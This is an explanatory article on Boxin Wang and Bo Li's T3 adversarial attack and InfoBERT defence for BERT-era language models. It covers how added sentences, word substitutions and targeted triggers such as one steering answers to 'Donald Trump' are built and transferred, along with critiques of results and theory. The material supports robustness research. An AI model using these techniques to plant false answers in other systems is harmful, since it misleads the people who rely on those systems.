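# T3 and InfoBERT: Boxin Wang and Bo Li's early work on language-model robustness

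## What it takes to test a language model against altered text

T3 and InfoBERT come from early research into the robustness of language models, meaning how well a model keeps giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its input text. T3 is an attack that generates sentences an attacker can add to a text to push a model towards a particular wrong answer. InfoBERT is a defence that trains a model so that altered text misleads it less often. Boxin Wang led both projects, with Bo Li, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

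Wang, Li and their co-authors posted the attack first, in December 2019, under the name AdvCodec, which is still the name of a code repository on GitHub. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020) renamed it *T3* when they presented it in November 2020 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) came out of Boxin Wang's summer internship at Microsoft Dynamics 365 AI Research, where four of the co-authors worked. They posted the paper in 2020, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2021. The group later returned to both methods in its benchmarks AdvGLUE (2021) and DecodingTrust (2023).

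### The models and their tasks

Both papers deal mainly with BERT and its relatives. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the original at Google in two stages. In pre-training, the network processes about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text on both sides. In fine-tuning, a developer adds one output layer and trains the whole network a little further on labelled examples of a single task, so each task gets its own model. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, used nearly the same method but trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped a second pre-training task, predicting whether two passages followed one another. These were the leading models of 2018 to 2020. Far larger ones have long since replaced them, and results on BERT and RoBERTa are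 about the models of that period.

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (1,024 numbers in the large version of BERT). Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Many attacks carry out some steps on the embeddings, then convert the results back into words.

T3 targets sentiment classifiers and question-answering models. A sentiment classifier takes a review and outputs "positive" or "negative", or a number of stars. The standard dataset for question answering is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of the accompanying passage, so the model only has to mark where the answer starts and ends. Researchers score the model by exact match or by F1, which gives partial credit when the marked words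 overlap with the right ones.

InfoBERT's experiments again use question answering and add natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. For example, "A kid with a red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". The usual NLI datasets are SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs derived from image captions, and MultiNLI, which covers more genres.

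### Why text is harder to attack than images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs while a person would still give the original answer. The best-known examples are images. Each pixel is a number, and the gradient of the model's error shows whether making that pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and the classifier's answer changes even though the picture looks the same.

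Text spoils this in two ways. Words are discrete. If an attacker shifts the embedding of "good" slightly in the harmful direction, the result is almost always a point that belongs to no word at all. The usual way round is to use the gradient as a hint about which real word to try next. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, replace a token with embedding $e$ by the vocabulary item whose embedding $e'$ minimises

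$$(e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e} L$$

where $L$ is the model's loss measured against the answer the attacker wants. The product estimates how far $L$ would move if the attacker made the swap. It is a straight-line estimate, though, and a change of word can be a long jump, so the search keeps several candidates for each position and runs the model to see which really work best.

Preserving meaning is the harder problem. An imperceptible change to an image doesn't alter what it shows, but changing one word in a text can change the correct answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) compare a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 with a similar-looking one that states a different fact, that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Word embeddings are not a reliable way to check that meaning is preserved. The TextBugger paper, which introduces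 one of the attacks described below, reports that "worst" and "better" are close together in some embedding spaces because they appear in similar contexts.

The InfoBERT paper has a formal definition that makes the human reader part of the test. Write $F$ for the model and $o$ for an "oracle", such as a person, who always knows the right answer. Then $x'$ is an adversarial version of the sentence $x$ if

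$$F(x) = o(x) = o(x') \quad\text{but}\quad F(x') \neq o(x').$$

The definition requires that the model was right about the original, that the right answer has stayed the same, and that the model is now wrong. It also requires that no word's embedding move further than a set distance $\epsilon$. This condition compares the original and altered sentences word by word, which suits word replacement. An added sentence has no counterpart in the original, so the definition leaves out the kind of attack T3 makes, although Wang and colleagues also test InfoBERT on added sentences.

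### What the attacker may change, know and aim for

An appended-sentence attack adds a sentence before or after the original text and leaves that text unchanged. Jia and Liang introduced the best-known one, AddSent, for SQuAD. Their program alters the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names with similar names. It then picks a fake answer of the right type and uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" yields "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. AddSent then tests each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the most damaging one. It lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4%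 to 36.4%. A variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without testing it on the model.

Word-substitution attacks edit the text itself. One of them is *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), which Bo Li worked on before T3. It picks out the most influential words and alters each in whichever of five ways hurts the model most: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character ("fo0lish"), or replacing the word with a near-synonym. In the white-box setting, the attacker has access to the model's internals and uses its gradients to find the influential words. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit text and see the answer and its confidence score. In black-box tests against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services, TextBugger succeeded on every film review.

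TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is black-box only and replaces words only with near-synonyms. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence drops. Starting with the word that mattered most, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or that change the whole sentence too much, according to an automatic similarity score. It then makes the best swap and moves to the next word until the label flips. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. On SNLI it fell from 89.4% to 4.0% with 18.5% of the words changed, or one or two words in sentences averaging eight.

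In all of these attacks, any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve but more useful for planting false information. Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers are targeted attacks. Each trigger is a short string of tokens, found with white-box access to the model and meant to have the same effect on any input. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SQuAD, they chose "donald trump" as the target answer to every "who" question, and the model their trigger was built for gave exactly that answer 48.3% of the time.

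An attacker without access to the target model can still make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope they transfer, meaning that they also work on the target. Transfer rates vary widely. The same "who" trigger succeeded 21.9% of the time on a second question-answering model and 4.2% on a third. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's changes transferred better on SNLI than on film reviews, where BERT still classified about 90% of the reviews correctly when the attack had used a simpler network as its surrogate.

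### Who checks the answer

These numbers mean little unless altering the text leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the attacks use widely different methods to ensure this.

| Attack | Change to the text | Access | Counts as success | Check on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | one sentence added to the passage | black-box | any wrong answer | crowdworkers vet each sentence |
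| TextBugger | typos and near-synonyms | either | any wrong label | similarity score, then a reader study |
| TextFooler | near-synonyms | black-box | any wrong label | similarity score, then judges on a sample |
| Universal triggers | the same few tokens added to every input | white-box | the chosen answer | for sentiment, a ban on sentiment words |

People can still answer most questions after AddSent alters the passage. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but AddSent picks the worst of up to five versions of each question, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. They scored 89.2% on AddOneSent, which doesn't have this effect. For TextBugger, readers still classified 94.9% of the altered texts correctly.

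TextFooler preserves the original label less reliably on NLI. Judges gave altered film reviews their original label 92% of the time, but altered SNLI pairs only 85%. Some of the remaining 15% will be ordinary disagreement between judges, but some comes from edits that change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues themselves note that changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" turns an entailment into a neutral pair. A model that changes its answer there is right, but the automatic count treats it as an error, so BERT's 4.0% probably somewhat understates its robustness. *TextGrad* (2022) argues more broadly that query-based attacks are prone to producing ambiguous or invalid text that can mislead human annotators too.

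Some universal triggers may change the correct answer. "Nobody", one of the strongest for NLI, made one model label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions when placed in front of the second sentence. But "nobody" is a negation, so a person might well stop answering "entailment" too. The longer triggers are gibberish, which a filter can catch, so a later paper on the same idea, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), tries to find natural-sounding ones.

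The most thorough check is in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), a dataset in which people write the attacks. Over three rounds, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write NLI examples until BERT, and later RoBERTa, got them wrong. They kept for testing only the examples whose labels other people had confirmed. Strictly speaking, ANLI doesn't alter existing text, since its writers compose the second sentence from scratch.

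Adversarial examples can also help defend a model. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or embeddings perturbed to raise its error. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data and attacked again, accuracy under attack on SNLI rose from 4.0% to 8.3%, a small gain. InfoBERT, which can work with or without adversarial training, adds a constraint on mutual information. Mutual information, $I(X;T)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $T$.

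### One model, several scores

Papers in this field report several measures that are easy to mix up. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. Its benign accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, is 90%. An attacker then alters those 900 reviews, and the model gets 540 of them wrong. The attack success rate counts only inputs the model first got right, so it is 540 out of 900, or 60%. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on the adversarial inputs. If the 100 reviews the model first got wrong still count as errors, robust accuracy is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. If the attacker specifically wanted a one-star rating and got it 405 times, the targeted success rate is 405 out of 900, or 45%.

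Now suppose people reread the 540 successes and find 90 in which the attack changed what the review means. Those 90 are not adversarial examples, and counting them as failed attacks lowers the success rate to 50% and raises robust accuracy to 45%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A tester might also turn the 450 confirmed successes into a fixed test set for other models. The original model scores 0% on that set because every example in it is one that model got wrong. The same thing happened in the first round of ANLI, where writers tried to fool BERT. BERT scores 0.0% on that round, while RoBERTa, trained on the same SNLI and MultiNLI data, scores 47.6%. In the second round, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa, which scores 25.4% compared with BERT's 28.9%. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing.

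## Generating an adversarial sentence with T3

T3 writes adversarial sentences automatically and aims for a particular answer, whereas AddSent depends on hand-written rules and crowdworkers and can't control which wrong answer the model gives. T3 converts an ordinary sentence into a list of numbers, adjusts them until the attacked model gives the answer the attacker wants, and converts the result back into words. The attacker adds the new sentence in front of a review or at the end of a SQuAD passage and changes nothing else.

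### Choosing a seed

T3 starts from a sentence called the seed. For a review, the seed can be any sentence from the review. For question answering, Wang and colleagues build it from the question. In one example, the passage is about a BBC series, the question is "Who ended the series in 1989?", and the correct answer is Jonathan Powell. A parser identifies who did what in the question by finding the verb and the phrases attached to it, and a set of rules then produces the statement "someone ended the series in 1989". Replacing "someone" with the answer the attacker wants gives the seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."

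This is an answer-targeted attack, because the attacker fixes the wording of the wrong answer in advance. In a position-targeted attack, the attacker fixes only where in the added sentence the model should find its answer. T3 first fills that position with words whose embeddings are close to those of the real answer, and may then change them along with the rest of the sentence.

The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of seed. In position-targeted attacks on BERT, seeds built from the question cut exact match on SQuAD from 81.2% to 29.3%. Seeds built from the passage sentence that contains the answer cut it only to 50.6%, and random sentences to 67.9%. Wang and colleagues think that question words attract more of the model's attention. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this. They reduced the sentence containing the answer to just the answer and the content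 words that also appeared in the question, then shuffled them. BERT's exact match rose by four points for the best of the random orders.

### Encoding the seed along its tree

A parser then links each word of the seed to the word it depends on, which produces a tree. In the example, "ended" is at the top, "Trump", "series" and "1989" are directly below it, and "Donald", "the" and "in" are below those.

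The encoder is a Child-Sum Tree-LSTM. An LSTM is an older type of neural network with learned gates that control how much of its running state to keep at each step. An ordinary LSTM reads a sentence in word order, while the tree version works from the bottom of the tree to the top. At each word, it adds up the states of the words directly below, each joined to a code for its grammatical relation (such as subject or object), and combines the sum with the word itself, so the state at the root summarises the whole sentence.

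T3 has two variants. T3(SENT) perturbs only the root state, which changes the whole sentence at once. T3(WORD) perturbs the states of individual words, which Wang and colleagues call leaf embeddings, so it can replace one word and leave the others alone. For example, it changed "I had an emergency situation" to "I had an appalled situation".

The encoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to turn a sentence into numbers and then recover the same sentence. For a sentence $x$ with tree $s$, encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{G}$, training minimises

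$$-\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{G}}\big(x \mid s, \mathcal{E}(x,s)\big)\right]$$

which is low when the decoder gives the original words a high probability. Wang and colleagues trained the pair on Yelp reviews and used it for Wikipedia passages too.

### Perturbing the encoding

Let $z$ be the encoding and $z^*$ the change that T3 makes to it. T3 looks for the $z^*$ that minimises

$$\|z^*\|_p + c\, f(z + z^*).$$

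The first term is the size of the change, and keeping it small keeps the new sentence close to the seed. The second is a margin loss, which measures how far the attacked model is from giving the target answer. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. For a classifier with a raw score, or logit, $Z_i$ for each class $i$, and a target class $t$, the margin loss is

$$f = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

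The published formula subtracts $Z_i$ where it should subtract $Z_t$. This is a misprint, because $i$ is defined only inside the inner maximum. The question-answering version just below it uses the target index, and so does the same loss in *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a later attack from the group.

Suppose the attacker wants five stars for a one-star review, and $\kappa$ is 2. With the seed in front of the review, the classifier's logit is 4.0 for one star, −0.5 for five stars and something in between for the other ratings. The loss is $4.0 - (-0.5) = 4.5$. Some steps later, the one-star logit has fallen to 1.2, still the highest of the four ratings other than five stars, and the five-star logit has risen to 2.7. The loss is $1.2 - 2.7 = -1.5$. The classifier already outputs five stars, but the loss can still fall, so the optimiser widens the lead. Once the lead reaches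 2, the loss stays at −2, and the optimiser can improve the objective only by making the perturbation smaller.

For question answering, T3 adds two of these losses, one for the position where the answer starts and one for where it ends. It runs 100 steps of gradient descent and finds $c$ and $\kappa$ by binary search. T3 is a white-box attack because it backpropagates through the attacked model.

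### Decoding the result

The decoder goes down the seed's tree from the root, level by level. For a word $j$ below a parent word $i$, it computes

$$h_j = \text{LSTM}([h_i; w_i; d_{ij}])$$

from the parent's state $h_i$, the embedding $w_i$ of the word it has just chosen for the parent, and a code $d_{ij}$ for the grammatical relation between them. A further layer converts $h_j$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the decoder picks the word with the highest score. This operation is called an argmax. Since the tree stays the same, so do the number of words and their arrangement. In the example, T3(SENT) turned the seed into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model's answer changed from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump.

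The argmax is a problem for gradient descent because a small change in the scores usually leaves the same word on top, so the gradient is zero. During optimisation, T3 therefore uses a softmax, which gives each word a weight that changes smoothly with its score. It first divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$. If two words score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.25$. T3 gradually lowers the temperature, so the blend of words approaches a single word. It then uses the argmax to write the final sentence.

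Two further rules apply to question answering. In an answer-targeted attack, the decoder copies the target answer from the seed unchanged, because decoding might otherwise change a name such as "Donald Trump". The new sentence must also share no words with the passage sentence that contains the correct answer, so that it doesn't contradict the passage. If the two sentences share any words, the optimisation continues, and the attack fails if the steps run out.

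### Results on reviews

Wang and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM-based classifier called SAM, both of which predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with about 70% accuracy. They tried to make the classifiers predict five stars for reviews rated below three stars and one star for reviews rated above three.

Their main baseline was *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), a method designed for attacking translation and summarisation models. Seq2Sick also follows gradients, but after each step it moves every embedding back to the nearest real word. It also uses a penalty called group lasso, which pushes the change to most words to exactly zero. Wang and colleagues replaced its loss with one for classification and let it edit only the added sentence.

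In the white-box setting, T3(WORD) got the target rating from BERT 99.0% of the time and Seq2Sick 97.4%. The difference was larger when BERT was a black box and SAM was the surrogate, with T3(WORD) succeeding 49.9% of the time and Seq2Sick 21.8%. TextFooler succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but it normally edits the review itself, and here it too could edit only the added sentence.

These figures are for T3(WORD). T3(SENT) produces better sentences but is a much weaker attack. BERT still classified 36.3% of reviews correctly under white-box T3(SENT), compared with 0.7% under T3(WORD). Wang and colleagues also took sentences generated against one BERT classifier and tested them on another with the same architecture but different parameters. With the sentence at the front of the review, the second classifier gave the target rating 82.0% of the time for T3(WORD) and 21.7% for T3(SENT).

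### Results on questions

For question answering, they attacked BERT and BiDAF, an LSTM-based system from 2016, using the same 1,000 SQuAD questions as Jia and Liang. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| T3(WORD), position-targeted, white-box | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| T3(WORD), answer-targeted, white-box | 43.2 | 21.0 |
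| T3(SENT), position-targeted, white-box | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| T3(WORD), position-targeted, surrogate of the same architecture | 32.3 | 18.9 |
| T3(WORD), position-targeted, surrogate of the other architecture | 52.8 | 29.2 |
| AddSent | 46.8 | 25.3 |

BERT kept 37% of its original F1 and BiDAF only 25%, which suggests that BERT is the less fragile of the two. Wang and colleagues argue that BERT is especially fragile because its F1 fell by 55.4 points and BiDAF's by 53.0, but BiDAF started with a lower F1.

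T3's clearest advance is in targeted attacks. T3(WORD) made BERT give exactly the chosen answer to 43.4% of questions, compared with 1.4% for universal triggers. For BiDAF, the rates were 71.2% and 21.2%. The comparison somewhat favours T3, because T3 optimises a new sentence for every question while a universal trigger has to work on all of them.

T3's results are less impressive when its sentences are transferred to another model. It beats AddSent when the surrogate has the same architecture as the target, but loses to it when the architectures differ, on both BERT and BiDAF. AddSent may benefit from testing its sentences on the target, but Jia and Liang had already seen a similar pattern with AddAny, which searches for any string of words, grammatical or not, that confuses a model. The strings AddAny found for BiDAF cut that model's F1 to 4.8%, but another model, Match-LSTM, still scored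 58.4% on them. On AddSent's sentences for BiDAF, Match-LSTM scored only 32.7%. Optimising hard against one model seems to exploit quirks that other models don't share, while a sentence that resembles the question fools most models of that period.

To test whether the tree structure helps, Wang and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with an ordinary one that processes the sentence word by word. This version cut BiDAF's exact match only to 51.3%, compared with 29.3% for T3(SENT) and 15.0% for T3(WORD). The tree autoencoder was also much better at reproducing its input, with a reconstruction loss of 0.63 compared with 1.43, partly because its decoder is given the sentence's structure. The experiment shows that T3 needs a good autoencoder, but it doesn't separate the benefit of grammar from that of accurate reconstruction.

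### When others ran T3

Cao and colleagues ran T3's official code as a baseline for TASA, their own attack on question-answering models. They used its black-box, targeted configuration on the SQuAD development set. T3 lowered BERT's exact-match score from 80.9% to 71.6%, a smaller drop than TextFooler (to 67.2%), AddSent (to 57.8%) or TASA (to 40.1%) caused. T3 did much better on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, where it lowered BERT's score from 56.9% to 30.5%.

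The SQuAD result is well below even the 52.8% that the original paper reported for transfer between architectures. Cao and colleagues say they did their best to reproduce their baselines' published results but used quite different configurations. At the least, the strength of T3's black-box attack on SQuAD depends heavily on the set-up.

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) has far stronger results for black-box T3, with BERT at 16.11% exact match and 8.79% F1 on SQuAD. These scores can't both be right under the standard metric, because an exact match also gets full marks on F1, so average F1 can't be lower than exact match. In the same paper's results for yes/no questions, BERT and LongT5 have identical scores to the second decimal place for several attacks, including T3. I would not rely on any of these numbers.

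### Whether the added sentences are valid tests

Jia and Liang consider an added sentence valid if it doesn't contradict the correct answer. The seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" is invalid because it gives the question a second answer. The final sentence is valid because it refers to a program and 1988 instead of the series and 1989.

T3's only safeguard, the ban on shared words, is weak. "Donald Trump cancelled it that year" would share no words with the sentence about Jonathan Powell and would still contradict it. The published examples also don't all obey the ban. "We are non-consecutive defined by sammi proof system" shares "are", "defined" and "proof" with the sentence that contains the answer, so the actual check was presumably looser than described. People had vetted AddSent's sentences, and when Jia and Liang inspected 100 of its successful attacks, they found only one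 that could be read as answering the question.

Reviews have no answer sentence, so the ban can't help there, and an added sentence may express an opinion. T3(WORD) added this sentence to a positive review of a café: "It's quite busy and thieves very big but people don't normally stay accusing". A reader who took it seriously might reasonably lower the rating.

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving crowdworkers 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task and taking majority votes. Human accuracy on sentiment analysis fell from 95% to 82% with either variant. Human F1 on question answering fell from 91.0% to 81.8% with T3(SENT) and 82.9% with T3(WORD).

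They reply that most of the wrong answers to questions weren't the fake answer, and that much of the fall was noise from tied votes, which they had settled at random. Settling every tie in favour of the answer closest to the truth raised F1 from 82.9% to 89.2%. But that rule can't lower the score, and it would probably raise the score on the unaltered passages too. Their only explanation for the larger fall on sentiment is a suggestion that longer texts are harder, but the added sentence made the texts only about 12 tokens longer.

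The T3 paper also argues that T3 compares well with AddSent, which lowered human performance by about 14%. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because, like T3, it gives people one version of each question, and it lowered human F1 by only 3.4 points.

The crowdworkers also judged the quality of the writing, preferring T3(SENT) to T3(WORD) in 65.7% of pairs on sentiment and 69.5% on questions. Those votes compared only the two versions of T3, but Cao and colleagues had 63 people rank 150 sets of altered SQuAD passages from T3, TextFooler and TASA, with 1 as the best rank. T3 came last with an average of 2.64, against 1.52 for TextFooler and 1.83 for TASA. One passage in their instructions, evidently T3's, ends with "Some and his wife", followed by a placeholder for an unknown word, "of white" and another placeholder. T3's autoencoder was trained on restaurant and shop reviews, so it may lack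 the vocabulary for a passage about Martin Luther's marriage.

T3 did best of the three on validity. Raters found that the correct answer still held in 85.9% of its passages, compared with 79.9% for TextFooler and 79.1% for TASA. Cao and colleagues attribute this to T3 leaving the original text intact. They also call its added sentences meaningless, which may help because a sentence that asserts nothing can't contradict the passage.

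## Fine-tuning a model to resist attack with InfoBERT

InfoBERT changes how a developer fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa, but not the network's design. It adds two terms to the quantity that training maximises, both meant to make the model depend less on words an attacker could exploit. In their slides on the method, Wang and colleagues use T3's attack on question answering as a motivating example, although the paper's experiments use other attacks.

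### The objective

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the words of the input, $T_1,\dots,T_n$ their embeddings, and $Y$ the correct label. Let $Z$ be the network's final state for a marker at the start of the input, which serves as a summary of the whole text. InfoBERT maximises

$$I(Y;T)-\beta R+\alpha A,\qquad\text{where}\quad R=n\sum_{i} I(X_i;T_i)\quad\text{and}\quad A=\sum_{j=1}^{M} I(Z;T_{k_j}).$$

The first term rewards embeddings that help to predict the label. The second penalises embeddings for carrying information about the individual words. The third rewards a summary $Z$ that shares information with $M$ selected words. Wang and colleagues call these anchored features, though the abstract in the ICLR record calls them robust features. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

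The first two terms together are a version of the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. A representation should keep whatever predicts the label and discard everything else about the input. The hope is that the discarded part includes the accidental clues that attacks rely on.

Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for embeddings with 1,024 dimensions, so InfoBERT estimates each term in a different way. The first term, $I(Y;T)$, equals $H(Y) - H(Y\mid T)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Training can't change $H(Y)$, and the model's cross-entropy loss is always at least $H(Y\mid T)$. Lowering the cross-entropy, as ordinary fine-tuning does, therefore raises a lower bound on $I(Y;T)$.

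The second term needs an upper bound, because training is meant to reduce it:

$$I(X;T)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}[\log p(t\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(t)}[\log p(t\mid x)].$$

This compares an embedding's probability given its own text with its probability given an unrelated text. If the two are equal on average, the embeddings reveal nothing about the text.

InfoBERT estimates the third term with InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). A small network scores how well a word's embedding matches the summary $Z$. Training raises the scores of anchored words relative to those of the words not selected.

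### Selecting the anchored words

To choose the anchored words, InfoBERT computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to each word's embedding and ranks the words by the length of that gradient. A long gradient means a small shift in the embedding would change the loss a lot. Wang and colleagues treat the words with the longest gradients as easy to attack and those with the shortest, typically punctuation and words like "the", as uninformative. They keep the words in between, which for NLI are those whose rank divided by $n$ is between 0.5 and 0.9.

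Take the ten-word sentence "The two women at the table are quietly playing cards", with invented gradient lengths:

| Rank | Word | Gradient length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.02 | rejected as uninformative |
| 2 | at | 0.03 | rejected as uninformative |
| 3 | The | 0.04 | rejected as uninformative |
| 4 | are | 0.05 | rejected as uninformative |
| 5 | table | 0.11 | anchored |
| 6 | quietly | 0.14 | anchored |
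| 7 | two | 0.19 | anchored |
| 8 | women | 0.22 | anchored |
| 9 | cards | 0.31 | anchored |
| 10 | playing | 0.58 | rejected as easy to attack |

InfoNCE uses the five anchored words as positive examples and the other five as negative examples. With the question-answering thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95, only "women" and "cards" would remain. The selection takes little compute because it needs only one gradient calculation and doesn't perturb the text.

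The example also shows a weakness of the rule. A word can have a long gradient because it is fragile or because it is important evidence. If the second sentence of the NLI pair is "Two women are eating", "playing" may be the word that decides the answer. The rule also rejects a fixed share of the words, even if none of them are easy to attack.

### Testing the theory

Wang and colleagues offer two theorems to support the second term. The checks below are derived from their published formulas, except where another source is named.

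Theorem 3.1 amounts to the inequality $I(X;T) \le n\sum_i I(X_i;T_i)$, so limiting the information in each word's embedding also limits the information in the whole sequence. The inequality is correct, and for a deterministic embedding it holds even without the factor $n$. The loose bound does no harm, since the developer has to tune $\beta$ anyway.

The bigger problem is that training can hardly change $I(X_i;T_i)$. An embedding layer is essentially a lookup table. As long as no two words have exactly the same embedding, $T_i$ determines $X_i$, so $I(X_i;T_i)$ equals $H(X_i)$, which depends only on how often each word occurs in the data. Training can move two embeddings closer together, but this doesn't change $I(X_i;T_i)$ unless they coincide.

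Other researchers had already described this problem for neural networks in general. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) shows that the bottleneck objective for a deterministic network can be infinite or piecewise constant, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), $I(X;T)$ in several common kinds of deterministic network is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, such as words.

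InfoBERT gets round this by pretending that the embeddings are noisy. The appendix assumes that $p(t\mid x)$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on the real embedding, with a fixed variance. If the sample is the embedding itself, one of the options that Wang and colleagues allow, the penalty for word $k$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{j}\|t_j-t_k\|^2.$$

So in practice the "information" penalty pulls word embeddings towards each other. That could still help, because swapping one word for another would then move the model's input a shorter distance. But the real network has no such noise, and its later layers could learn to magnify the smaller differences.

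Theorem 3.2 is meant to connect the penalty to robustness. It bounds the gap $|I(Y;T)-I(Y;T')|$, where $T'$ is the embeddings of the adversarial text, by a constant plus terms that depend on $I(X_i;T_i)$ and on the same quantity for the adversarial text. One step of the published proof is wrong because it multiplies an inequality by $B\log(1/B)$ without reversing it, although $B$ is always above 4.7 and the factor is therefore negative. Dropping the negative term repairs that step and leaves a constant, $\log C$, plus terms that are never negative. Here $C$ is the largest number of altered versions that the attacker may make of any one sentence.

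Even the repaired bound is too loose to be informative. NLI has three labels, so neither $I(Y;T)$ nor the gap can exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10 using natural logarithms. The $\log C$ term alone reaches that limit when an attacker can choose among three versions of a sentence. If each of ten words has two permitted forms, $C$ can reach 1,024 and $\log C$ can reach 6.93.

The gap is also a poor measure of the drop in accuracy. By the paper's definition, a person still gives the original answer to an adversarial example, so the altered text still determines the label. If the embeddings keep different words distinct, $I(Y;T)$ and $I(Y;T')$ both equal $H(Y)$, so the gap is zero even if the model gets every adversarial example wrong.

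The third term also has problems as a measure of mutual information. InfoNCE with $N$ candidates gives a lower bound of $\log N$ minus the loss, so the estimate can't exceed $\log N$. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound is loose whenever the true value is larger. *Unsupervised Video Representation Learning by Bidirectional Feature Prediction* (2020) points out that the bound is valid only if the negative examples are independent random draws. InfoBERT doesn't meet this condition, because its negatives are words it has rejected.

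The term may still be useful. The video paper also used hand-picked negatives and couldn't get decent results without them. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) argues that the success of such methods may be only loosely connected to mutual information and depends strongly on the network and the estimator. InfoBERT's third term is easier to defend as a training exercise in which the summary has to match some words better than others.

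Published evidence also counts against bottlenecks as a defence, though it comes from image classifiers. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, re-tested models that had looked robust. On handwritten digits, a standard gradient attack drove accuracy to zero when restarted from enough random points. They concluded that the models had probably been obscuring their gradients, which misleads the attack without removing the adversarial examples. TextFooler doesn't use gradients, so that explanation doesn't carry over directly to InfoBERT, but their advice to test with stronger attacks still applies.

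### The original experiments

The main baseline is FreeLB, a form of adversarial training from 2020. With model parameters $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings $X$, methods of this type solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the small perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. FreeLB takes several inner steps, adds up the parameter gradients from them and then updates the model once. Two other baselines are SMART and ALUM. SMART uses adversarial perturbations to make the model's outputs change smoothly, and it limits each update. ALUM applies adversarial training during pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues ran FreeLB themselves but took the SMART and ALUM scores from the original papers.

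InfoBERT works with ordinary training or on top of FreeLB. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ANLI test set for the large versions of both models.

| Training data | Model | Plain | InfoBERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 33.2 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | BERT | 26.5 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Adversarial data added | RoBERTa | 53.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
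| Adversarial data added | BERT | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.2 |

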